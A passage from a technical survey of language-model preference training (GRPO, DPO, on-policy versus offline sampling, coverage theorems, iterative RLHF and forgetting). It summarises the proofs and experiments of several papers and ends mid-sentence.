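Penalizing wrong answers can also help training. For some questions, the correct answers gained more when GRPO also penalized the wrong ones, and removing the penalties from full training lowered average accuracy from 41.1% to 39.8%. Deng and colleagues' remedy, which they call NTHR (negative token hidden reward), weakens the penalty only on those tokens in wrong answers whose influence score exceeds a threshold. In the one-update test, NTHR increased the gain for every question, while weakening the penalty on the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less.

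Full training gave less clear results. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks, and the last column leaves out the two smallest, AIME24 and AMC, which have 30 and 40 problems:

| Model (training data) | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR | Change from GRPO on the three larger benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct (MATH) | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% | +0.7 points |
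| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (MATH) | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (MATH) | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (DeepScaler) | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (MATH) | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% | −1.2 |

NTHR has the higher average in every row, but on the three larger benchmarks it gains slightly in three rows and loses in two. For the largest model, the whole improvement comes from solving six more problems on AIME24 and AMC. The method clearly changes the probabilities it targets, but the benchmarks don't yet show that this makes the models better at mathematics.

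Later papers disagree about which wrong answers do the most harm. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theorem to models that call search tools and identifies two causes, wrong answers to which the model assigns low probability and wrong answers whose embeddings resemble those of correct ones. These match the two explanations for why preferred answers become less likely in DPO. *ANCORA* (2026) instead attributes the harm to small groups, where the few wrong answers sampled receive the whole downward push. But apart from the effect of GRPO's normalization, the update averaged over many groups still equals the exact gradient, so this concentration mainly adds noise. *ANCORA* also attributes the earlier findings to groups that contain only wrong answers, but Deng and colleagues excluded such groups, which produce no update in standard GRPO anyway.

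All these tests of lazy likelihood displacement used problems with a checkable answer. With a learned reward model, GRPO pushes down every reply that scores below its group's average, even if people would find it acceptable. Such replies may share even more wording with the group's best reply than a wrong solution shares with a correct one. The same interference could therefore be common in RLHF, but these experiments don't measure it.

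## What is proved about sampling from the current model

The kernel formulas describe how an update changes the model once each training answer has a reward or a preference. They don't cover how well those rewards or preferences identify what people want, which depends on the answers annotators compared.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the starting model gives B once in a thousand samples. Of 1,000 pairs sampled from this model, only about two contain both answers, and there is a 14% chance that none does. Without such a pair, the DPO loss on this prompt does not depend on how likely the policy is to give B rather than A. Training on other prompts can then make B the policy's more likely answer, although nobody has judged it. If there is only one such pair, one mistaken judgement can also make B more likely than A. If the next 1,000 pairs came from a policy that gives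 B half the time, about 500 would contain both answers.

The usual measure of coverage is the largest ratio

$$C = \max_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the training answers and $\pi$ is the policy of interest. In the example, $C = 0.5/0.001 = 500$. If $e(y)$ is the error of the learned reward on answer $y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[e(y)^2] \le C\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[e(y)^2]$$

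so an error that looks negligible on the training data can be up to 500 times larger under the policy. As with response coverage, the measure behind the proofs of slow learning, a larger value is worse. But response coverage concerns how readily a policy gives the best answer, whereas $C$ concerns how well the data represent a policy.

Annotators can judge new samples from the current model, which adds information about what people prefer. An existing reward model can also score the samples, but this adds no new information about those preferences. The theorems differ in which of these two sources of feedback they assume.

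### What offline DPO requires of its data

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies sampling from the current model without collecting new judgements. It compares offline DPO with RLHF that fits a reward model once to the same comparisons and then samples from the policy. It assumes that each method's learned reward has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ over the reference model's answers. For DPO, the learned reward is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

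Offline DPO then falls short of the best KL-penalized objective by at most order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{glo}}$ is the largest coverage ratio over all policies. Requiring $C_{\text{glo}}$ to be small is very demanding, because a policy could put all its probability on the answer that the reference model gives least often. With $10^{470}$ possible answers of a hundred tokens, that answer has probability at most $10^{-470}$ under the reference model, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{470}$.

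If $C_{\text{glo}}$ is infinite, DPO can fail completely. The proof uses a reference model that gives two answers and never a third. Suppose both answers have a true reward of 0, $\beta$ is 0.1, and DPO's implied reward is −0.01 for each, so the mean squared error is only 0.0001. DPO has then multiplied both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% of the probability must go to the third answer. This makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite, and therefore the penalty too.

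A softmax model gives every answer some probability, so the infinite penalty is an idealization. If the reference model gave the third answer probability $10^{-20}$, the penalty would be about 0.4 in units of reward. The third answer could still be terrible, and the data would contain no evidence against it.

RLHF averages its KL penalty over the policy's own answers, so the penalty rises when the policy starts giving the third answer. If all learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, no policy's average learned reward can exceed the reference model's by more than $2R'$, so the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues prove that RLHF falls short by at most an amount of order $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{KL}}$ covers only policies within this KL distance.

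$C_{\text{KL}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ but can still be very large. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy may give an answer up to $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, times as often as the reference model. The separation also depends on the rewards being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model gave the third answer an unlimited score.

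Their hybrid method, HyPO, trains on the fixed comparisons with DPO's loss and adds a penalty $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. It estimates the penalty from fresh samples, which need neither labels nor a reward model.

Training can also shift probability from the answers in the training data to a better one. Song and colleagues consider three equally likely answers with features $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$. If annotators compare only the second and third and prefer the second, a step along the difference of their features, $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, changes the three logits by $+\tfrac12$, $0$ and $-\tfrac12$. The probability of the first answer rises from 0.333 to 0.506, although no comparison included it, while that of the second falls to 0.307. If the true reward is linear in the features, the first answer is the best, and the second answer's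 decline is benign.

### Fresh judgements in every round

Collecting new preferences during training allows a stronger result. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse DPO in rounds. Each round samples pairs of responses from the current policy, obtains new preferences for them and fits the policy to that batch alone. The policies are softmax linear, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$, and the target $\theta^*$ is the optimum of the KL-penalized objective.

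Their measure of coverage compares two policies by how much the features vary among each policy's answers to the same prompt. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features under $\pi$. The coverage of the target $\pi^*$ by $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which $C\,V(\pi) - V(\pi^*)$ has no negative eigenvalue. With two answers, A and B, the variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of A. If the target gives A and B equally often, the starting model in the earlier example has a coverage of about $0.25/0.001 = 250$.

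Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage among policies within distance $r$ of the target. If the current policy is at distance $r_k$, then after fitting a batch of $n$ comparisons the distance is, with high probability, at most

$$r_{k+1} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{n}\, C(r_k)}$$

where $c$ collects constants and a logarithm. A policy closer to the target produces more informative pairs, and these bring the next policy closer still. To see the effect, set $c = 1$, use the general bound $C(r) \le e^{2r}$, and start at a distance of 5 with batches of about 22,000:

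| Comparisons so far | Distance with new samples each round | Distance with all pairs from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 44,000 | 0.018 | 0.71 |
| 66,000 | 0.007 | 0.58 |

By the same formula, pairs from the starting model alone would reach a distance of 0.018 only after 66 million comparisons.

The offline column follows the form of a lower bound that Kim and colleagues prove. They construct a set of nearly uniform targets and a lopsided starting model that rarely gives the answers needed to tell the targets apart. The bound covers every method whose preference labels all concern pairs from the starting model, so it also covers RLHF with a reward model fitted once to those pairs. When $\beta$ is about $1/R$, where $R$ is the largest allowed distance, reaching a distance $\varepsilon$ takes

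$$n_{\text{offline}} = \Omega\!\left(\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2} + C(R)\,\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

comparisons in total. Both methods need about $C(R)$ comparisons before they can learn anything. After that, fresh sampling removes coverage from the term that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Kim and colleagues call this an exponential separation in overhead, but ordinary sampling error remains. For very precise targets, the saving is a factor of about $C(R)/R^2$, up to logarithms.

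The constants are far from practical. With ten features, $R = 5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, $c$ is about 7 million before the logarithm, and with $C(r) = e^{2r}$ the guarantee holds only for batches of at least several hundred billion comparisons. The proof also assumes that the target belongs to the policy class, that each round solves its optimization exactly, and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. If an AI judge supplies the comparisons, training converges to the judge's preferences.

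Every round in this scheme uses the original reference model. Kim and colleagues object to using the previous policy as the reference, because repeated rounds would eventually put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Huang and colleagues recommend using the previous policy because they want this effect, since they aim for the highest reward.

The theory also suggests that if coverage improves fast enough as the policy approaches the target, large batches of labels are needed only at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, for precision.

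### A sampler that needs only two rounds

On-policy sampling still does worse when the starting model has poor coverage. Kim and colleagues avoid this with a hybrid sampler that takes half its pairs from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen before training. They choose the fixed distribution to minimize the largest uncertainty about any answer's reward. When the only answers are A and B, this distribution gives each half the time, however rarely the starting model gives B.

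The designed pairs make the first estimate roughly accurate for every answer, so the policy built from it covers the target well. The second round samples from that policy to make the estimate precise. For small enough $\varepsilon$, each round needs about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $d$ is the number of features, and the bound no longer depends on $C(R)$.

This algorithm looks difficult to apply to a language model. It solves a separate design problem for each prompt over all possible answers, and it needs fixed features that determine the reward. The answers it selects as most informative may also be strings that no annotator could sensibly compare.

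### Counting only the top-ranked answer

The results so far concern the whole policy. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, instead considers only the answer that the learned reward model ranks first. The "temperature-zero regret" is the true reward of the best answer minus the true reward of this top-ranked one. The greedy methods optimize the current reward estimate under a KL penalty, with no bonus for exploring uncertain answers.

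Suppose the true reward of A exceeds that of B by 1, but the reward model estimates a difference of 0.5. A is still on top, so the temperature-zero regret is zero. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives both equally often, the optimal policy gives A 73% of the time and the learned one gives it 62%, so the policy as a whole is still wrong. The rates for the whole policy below are earlier results by Wu and colleagues (2025), as Kang summarizes them:

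| What counts as an error | Total over $T$ online rounds | After $n$ offline comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference from the optimal policy | $O(\log T)$ | $O(1/n)$ |
| A wrong top-ranked answer | bounded | $O(e^{-cn})$ |

The fast rates depend on Kang's assumption that, under every reward function the learner may consider, each prompt has one best answer that beats all others by at least a fixed margin. The temperature-zero regret is then either zero or at least some positive constant. The learner only has to rule out the reward functions with positive regret, and its chance of failing falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The proof compares reward functions on answers sampled from the reference model, which also generates the answers in the offline comparisons. Online comparisons come from other policies, but bounded rewards and a fixed $\beta$ limit how far those policies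 can move from the reference model, so the online guarantee still holds with worse constants.

This assumption excludes most reward models used in practice. If the parameters can change continuously from favouring answer A to favouring answer B, some setting in between must score the two equally and violate the margin. Kang acknowledges that the reward class in the paper's simulation violates the assumption, because it includes a reward of zero for every answer. The best reply to an ordinary prompt also usually has paraphrases that are nearly as good. Finding the top-ranked answer would also require searching all possible answers, and real systems can only rank a sample.

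### Why sampling should help when it adds no information

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) question whether fresh samples should help at all when only a reward model scores them. The reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from the original comparisons. By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, nothing computed from those comparisons can contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons themselves.

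Their equivalence theorem covers the case with no reference model and $\beta = 1$. Each policy $\pi$ then implies a reward $\log \pi(y)$ for every answer $y$. Suppose the reward model can represent these rewards and no others, and fitting it to the comparisons gives $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. The policy that maximizes average reward plus entropy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)}$, which is $\hat\pi(y)$. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons gives the same $\hat\pi$ in one step. A similar theorem equates RLHF with DPO when there is a reference model.

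This rules out any general claim that sampling from the current policy is valuable in itself. It is consistent with the convergence theorem for on-policy DPO, where every round adds new judgements, and with Song and colleagues' result, which assumes a learned reward that is accurate only on average and a separate bound on the reward model's scores. With an exact reward model, one could in principle compute the optimal policy without sampling from it. Kim and colleagues likewise note that a learner with access to exact reward differences can recover a linear target by regression, without repeated rounds.

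Online training often does better in practice, and Swamy and colleagues favour explaining this by a gap between generation and verification. For many tasks, recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to learn that a path should reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs far more examples because it has to learn the right direction in every cell.

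DPO doesn't avoid this difficulty by treating its log-probabilities as a reward. The logit of a token must reflect the value of all the ways in which the answer could continue:

$$Q(y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{\text{continuations}} e^{r(y)}$$

The reward $r$ may be a simple function of the finished answer even when $Q$ is very complicated. Reinforcement learning solves the planning problem of getting from $r$ to $Q$. Online training can therefore fit a simple reward model first and then search only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

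Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the policy class can represent the optimum and the rewards match, this two-stage procedure finds the maximum likelihood policy within the smaller set. The theorem doesn't show that neural networks learn simple reward models from fewer comparisons, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. It can be tested, since it implies that the advantage of online training should disappear with unlimited comparisons, with very short answers, or when judging an answer is as hard as writing it.

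### When older samples make learning faster

Even without the question of information, the freshest samples don't always give the fastest optimization. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study a method that draws new samples only after every $S$ gradient steps. It weights each sample by its reward and makes no correction for the age of the samples. With separate logits, positive average rewards and an unlimited number of samples, each step changes the logits by

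$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big(q_i r_i - J(q)\,p_i\big)$$

where $q$ is the policy that supplied the samples, $p$ is the current policy and $J(q)$ is the average reward under $q$. For $S = 1$ the two policies are the same, and this is the policy gradient $\eta\,p_i(r_i - J)$. For larger $S$, the steps pull $p$ toward a fixed target, $q_i r_i/J(q)$.

Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.3 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50. One on-policy step with $\eta = 1$ lowers the odds of the best answer against the runner-up by about 9%, because the runner-up is much more common. The first step on a new set of samples has the same effect, but the push on the runner-up fades as later steps approach the target. At the target, those odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the two rewards, 1/0.7, which makes them about 43% higher.

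Wang and colleagues prove that when there are $K$ possible answers and the best one starts with a small probability $x$, on-policy training needs at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ gradient steps to get close to the best reward. With $S$ of order $1/x$, training needs at most on the order of $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$ steps. For three answers and $x = 0.001$, these bounds are about a million and about 7,000 steps, ignoring constants. Once the policy is close to the optimum, the error shrinks as $1/t$ for every $S$, where $t$ is the number of gradient steps. If the policy starts out good, a large $S$ can lengthen the early phase of training.

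The advantage comes from the path the optimizer takes, since the older samples contain no extra information. Fitting each target, like a step of mirror descent, multiplies the best answer's odds by a factor that doesn't depend on how rare that answer is. The proof assumes unlimited samples, so an answer with a probability of 0.001 always contributes its exact share, whereas a real group of eight samples would contain it less than 1% of the time. The method also needs a meaningful zero for the reward. Adding 10 to every reward would reduce the 43% gain to 3%, and subtracting the average reward would make some weights negative, so the target would no longer be a probability distribution.

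### When the policy supplies the reward model's training data

In iterative RLHF, developers retrain the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's answers. The policy then affects both which answers get scored and the parameters of the reward model that will score later ones. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) derives the part of the gradient that ordinary training leaves out.

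Let $\phi$ be the reward model's parameters and $\phi^*(\theta)$ their values after full retraining on answers from policy $\pi_\theta$. This retraining minimizes the average loss $L(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\ell(y; \phi)]$, plus a regularizer that doesn't depend on the policy. The KL-penalized objective after retraining is $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule gives

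$$\nabla_\theta F = \nabla_\theta J + \Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\top} \nabla_\phi J$$

Ordinary policy-gradient methods use only the first term, as if the reward model were fixed. To find the other term, note that $\nabla_\phi L = 0$ at $\phi^*$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating this condition with respect to $\theta$, and writing $M$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to $\phi$, gives

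$$M\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\phi \ell(y;\phi^*)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)^\top\big]$$

Substituting this into the chain rule turns the missing term into another policy gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[s(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big], \qquad s(y) = -\,\bar g^{\top} M^{-1}\, \nabla_\phi \ell(y;\phi^*), \qquad \bar g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big]$$

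The term $s(y)$ is the rate at which the average score of the policy's answers changes as answer $y$ gets more weight in the retraining data. Accounting for retraining therefore means maximizing $r_{\phi^*}(y) + s(y)$, with the usual KL penalty.

A small example shows why the term matters. Suppose the reward model can learn only one number, a weight on length. A short answer has length 1 and a true value of 1, and a long answer has length 2 and a true value of 0.5. The policy gives each half the time, and annotators report the true values. Fitting by least squares gives a weight of 0.4:

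| Answer | True value | Learned score | Missing term $s$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0.4 | +0.36 | 0.76 |
| Long | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.36 | 0.44 |

Ordinary training moves the policy toward the long answer. Once the policy gives only that answer, retraining lowers the weight to 0.25, which gives the long answer its correct score of 0.5. The short answer scores 0.25 instead of 1, but the reward model's training error is zero because its data no longer includes short answers. Gauthier and colleagues call such a failure alignment collapse. Adding the term that ordinary training omits moves the policy toward the short answer.

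The reward model in the example is too simple to represent the true values, and the convergence theorem for on-policy DPO assumes that this does not happen. In simulations with small neural networks, Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was most likely when the reward model lacked capacity, and that a larger reward model could substantially improve ordinary iterative training.

Foresight is only a partial remedy, because the policy still maximizes the reward model's scores. If retraining uses squared error and can freely shift all scores by a constant, the average learned score equals the average true value, so maximizing one maximizes the other. This argument fails for the pairwise version because Bradley-Terry comparisons leave that constant undetermined, so $s(y)$ could reward an answer for inflating future scores. The derivation also assumes that retraining has a unique optimum,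 which is generally false for neural reward models.

The exact term requires inverting $M$, which is impractical for a large model, so foresighted policy optimization (FPO), the method Gauthier and colleagues propose, approximates it. When annotators score single answers, the approximation that needs the least computation adds a multiple of the change in an answer's score between the last two versions of the reward model. An answer whose score has just fallen was probably overrated, so it gets a penalty.

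Experiments tested FPO's pairwise versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, with another language model in place of human annotators. On 817 questions, a judge model preferred the lower-compute version 242 times and ordinary iterative training 201 times, with 374 ties. Another version, which used the annotator model's preferences to estimate the reward model's errors, beat ordinary training 440 to 256. Its larger lead may not come from foresight alone, because extra preference information was also available when its training answers were selected.

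## Experiments that vary where the training answers come from

The theorems on sampling assume simple policies, exact optimization or an unlimited number of samples. Experiments can test real networks, but changing the source of the training answers often also changes the loss, the number of labels or how far training moves the model. The conclusions a comparison can support depend on which of these it holds fixed.

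### Fresh samples and the negative gradient

PPO trains a policy on its own fresh answers and lowers the probability of the worse ones, an effect called a negative gradient. Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers does neither, so comparing the two methods doesn't show which difference matters. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) varied the two differences separately in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. DPO on a fixed data set has a negative gradient but uses no fresh answers. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) imitates every answer with a positive weight $e^{r/\beta}$, so it has no negative gradient even when it trains on fresh answers.

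They began with a toy problem with exact rewards, where an answer is a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. They then trained language models on tasks where the true reward depends only on an answer's length. A reward model learned from preference pairs supplied the scores for the online methods:

| Task | Best answers | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Min Length | as short as possible, so rare at the start | similar to the starting model's answers |
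| Mode Length | close to the data set's average length, so common at the start | similar to the starting model's answers |
| Skew Length | as short as possible, so rare at the start | 95% artificially shortened answers |

Fresh samples helped where the best answers were rare at the start. In Min Length and Skew Length, PPO reached short answers sooner when it sampled more often, and the benefit was larger in Skew Length. In Mode Length, the sampling frequency hardly mattered. Among offline methods, a negative gradient helped in the same two tasks. DPO did much better there than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, while the two methods did about equally well in Mode Length. Online DPO, which uses both fresh samples and a negative gradient, gave the best results in Min Length and Skew Length.

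These gains required no new information about preferences, because the reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the offline methods. Tajwar and colleagues expect ordinary preference data to resemble the harder tasks, since annotators tend to favour much longer answers than the starting model usually gives. In a more realistic test with Pythia-1.4B and AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human preferences, fresher samples again gave higher rewards with both RWR and the plain policy gradient. A large reward model replaced human judges throughout, so the experiments can't show whether human readers would notice the improvement.

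They also tracked the preferred answers during offline DPO. These answers lost probability along with the rejected ones when Pythia-1.4B was trained on AlpacaFarm, but gained probability when Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback often pairs a GPT-4 answer with a GPT-3.5 answer, so its pairs differ more than AlpacaFarm's, which fits the finding that similar pairs cause the decline. But the models also differed, and a larger model may be better able to raise the probability of one answer while lowering that of another.

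A lemma in the same paper connects this to the kernel. If the log-probability gradients of the preferred and rejected answers have an average inner product of zero or less throughout training, the preferred answers end up at least as likely with the negative gradient as without it. If the inner product is positive, the one-step formula gives the opposite result.

### The same loss with fresh and fixed answers

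Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the loss the same and changed only the source of the answers. They used IPO, a relative of DPO whose loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

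With $\beta = 0.1$, training on a pair aims to widen the gap between the log-ratios to 5 and then stops pushing.

Tang and colleagues used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human annotators to relabel four public data sets. Offline training used these labels directly, while online training used them to fit a smaller preference model, which then labelled new pairs of responses from the current policy. The policy and the smaller preference model each had 770 million parameters. To compare runs fairly, the researchers plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model.

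In both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy diverged from its starting point. Online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four data sets, with the largest differences in summarization and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the gap, because their results pool several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting. The comparison doesn't equalize compute, and online training uses more.

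To test whether online training does better because it uses a better range of answers, the researchers saved every pair from an online run with its label. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since the starting weights and the updates are the same. When they shuffled the pairs before training, the result was little better than with the ordinary offline data, except on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Shuffling changes only the order of the pairs, so order must account for most of the gap between online and offline training on the other data sets.

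Training on better answers didn't close the gap either. When the final online policy generated both answers in each pair and the large preference model labelled them, offline training improved only slightly on the starting model. Tang and colleagues regard this as a failure of the theory, which they take to predict a policy better than the one that generated the data. The theory supports that prediction less firmly than they suggest, because its optimum reweights the starting model and, with $\beta = 0.1$, can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The final online policy may have changed the odds between long answers by far more.

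Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. Pairing an answer from the starting model with one from the online policy after 800 steps worked better than pairing answers from steps 800 and 4,000. The original data, which closely resembled pairs from the starting model, were also hard to improve on. Making the two answers more different in quality didn't help by itself.

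### Good classifiers that write worse answers

An offline policy can serve as a classifier that picks whichever of two answers has the larger log-ratio to the reference model. The separate preference models were about 70 to 90% accurate on their training data, while offline policies peaked near 70%. The preference models were also more accurate on answers sampled during the online run, although their accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from their training data.

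Policies that classified preference pairs more accurately did not tend to write better answers. Online policies classified slightly less than half of the fixed preference pairs correctly, but wrote better answers than the offline policies. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. The preferred answers became less probable in all the runs, and their probability fell the most in offline training. This drop doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the probability of the rejected answers falls even more.

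Online training still did better on most of the data sets when the loss had no negative gradient, with Chatbot Arena again an exception. This loss, used in best-of-2 training, makes the model imitate the preferred answer of each pair and ignores the other. But with this loss, the shuffled online answers worked about as well as online training over the range of KL divergences that the runs reached. The order of the data therefore mattered much more when the loss pushed rejected answers down.

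The researchers repeated the comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, training on the shuffled online data came much closer to online training as the policy grew, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. Size wasn't the only change, because the larger models also used smaller batches and fewer steps.

### How old the samples can be

Both studies also tested answers that were only slightly out of date. In the length tasks, PPO used 64 answers per update but sampled between 64 and 256 at a time. With 256, the policy made four updates before sampling again, so the last update used answers from a policy three updates old. Even this small delay slowed progress in Min Length and Skew Length.

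Reusing the same answers was less harmful than training on stale ones. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. A method that only imitates the best of several samples did better with two passes than with one, but worse with many. Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance of reuse to its clipping. But clipping was also active when PPO trained on stale answers, so it doesn't explain why staleness hurt PPO and reuse did not.

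Tang and colleagues varied staleness by shuffling the saved online data to different degrees. Performance stayed the same with a little shuffling and fell sharply with more. Shuffling also trains the policy on answers from its own later versions, which no real system would do, so the result doesn't show how much delay is acceptable in practice. Neither study measured a system that generates and trains at the same time. The two studies suggest that how old the answers can be depends on the task and the loss, and that a rule stated only in numbers of updates would not carry over well to other settings.

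### Repeated rounds of DPO

More recent experiments by Kim and colleagues use current evaluation methods and a larger chat model. In a summarization test, they ran online DPO for five rounds. In each round, a small Pythia model generated two answers per prompt, a reward model labelled them, and the Pythia model trained on these pairs. Offline DPO trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs. Over five runs of each, online DPO kept improving, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch.

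Most updates in this "on-policy" method use stale samples because it samples new answers only once a round, so its advantage survives delays much longer than a single update. But the online version also received five sets of labelled pairs and the offline version only one, whereas the theorem in the same paper compares methods that use equal numbers of judgements. A fairer test would give the offline version five different sets of labelled pairs from the starting model.

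The chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback prompts and labels from ArmoRM. It measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent and a correction for answer length. The starting model scored 32.0%. Besides DPO, the table includes preference distillation, which replaces each yes-or-no label by the reward model's estimated probability, and REBEL, which fits changes in log-odds to differences in reward:

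| Method | Fixed data, end of training | Fresh data, after round 1 | Fresh data, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (3 rounds or epochs) | 41.3% | 39.8% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation (3) | 36.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| REBEL (5) | 33.9% | 40.8% | 42.9% |

Without the length correction, online DPO's lead shrinks from 4.2 points to 2.4. If the fixed pairs in the REBEL row came from the starting model, as in the summarization test, both versions drew their first answers from the same policy, so fresh sampling could not explain why one round beat five epochs on fixed data by seven points. Differences in the number of passes or the penalty strength could explain that gap.

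REBEL uses the previous policy as its reference, which Kim and colleagues expect to do harm over repeated rounds. Its win rate did fall, from 43.8% after the third round to 42.9% after the fifth. The win rate of a corrected version kept rising and ended at 44.1%. These differences are small, and the table gives no error estimates.

### What the model forgets

A model that improves at one task can lose ability at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared forgetting in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on one target task (following instructions, answering general knowledge questions or solving arithmetic puzzles), then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and two sets of safety prompts.

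One experiment compared GRPO with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One kind used correct answers from a much larger Llama model, and the other, called Self-SFT, used correct answers that the model itself had written before training. GRPO improved the target task with little loss on other tasks. For a similar gain, Self-SFT lost noticeably more on other tasks, and on instruction following, training on the larger model's answers caused an even larger loss. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in Self-SFT but also reduced the gain on the target task.

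Further tests help to locate the cause. Removing GRPO's KL penalty changed the balance between learning and forgetting very little, except when the Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning caused substantially less forgetting when new answers were drawn from the current model at the start of every epoch than when all the answers came from the initial model. Training on answers saved from a GRPO run also reduced forgetting. The comparison between the initial model's answers and each epoch's new answers is fairly direct evidence that fresh answers reduce forgetting, because both kinds of fine-tuning can use the same loss.

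Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from $\pi^*$ minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, and penalized reinforcement learning minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. As Lambert points out, the training samples come from the target policy in supervised fine-tuning and from the policy being trained in reinforcement learning. Researchers often call the supervised objective mode-covering, because it penalizes a policy for missing any of the target's answers. Reinforcement learning is mode-seeking, because a policy can do well by concentrating on some of those answers.

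In a simulation with bell curves, a mode-seeking objective lost more of the old task than a mode-covering one when the policy was a single curve, but less when the policy had two separate curves. With one curve, when each objective had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new task's curve, overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.70 under the mode-seeking objective and by 0.64 under the mode-covering one. With two curves, the mode-seeking objective moved one toward the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while the mode-covering objective reduced overlap with the old task by 0.12. The simulation gives each ability its own parameters, so it leaves out much of the interference that a kernel describes in a real network.

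### A proposed law of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that one number predicts forgetting, whatever the training method:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

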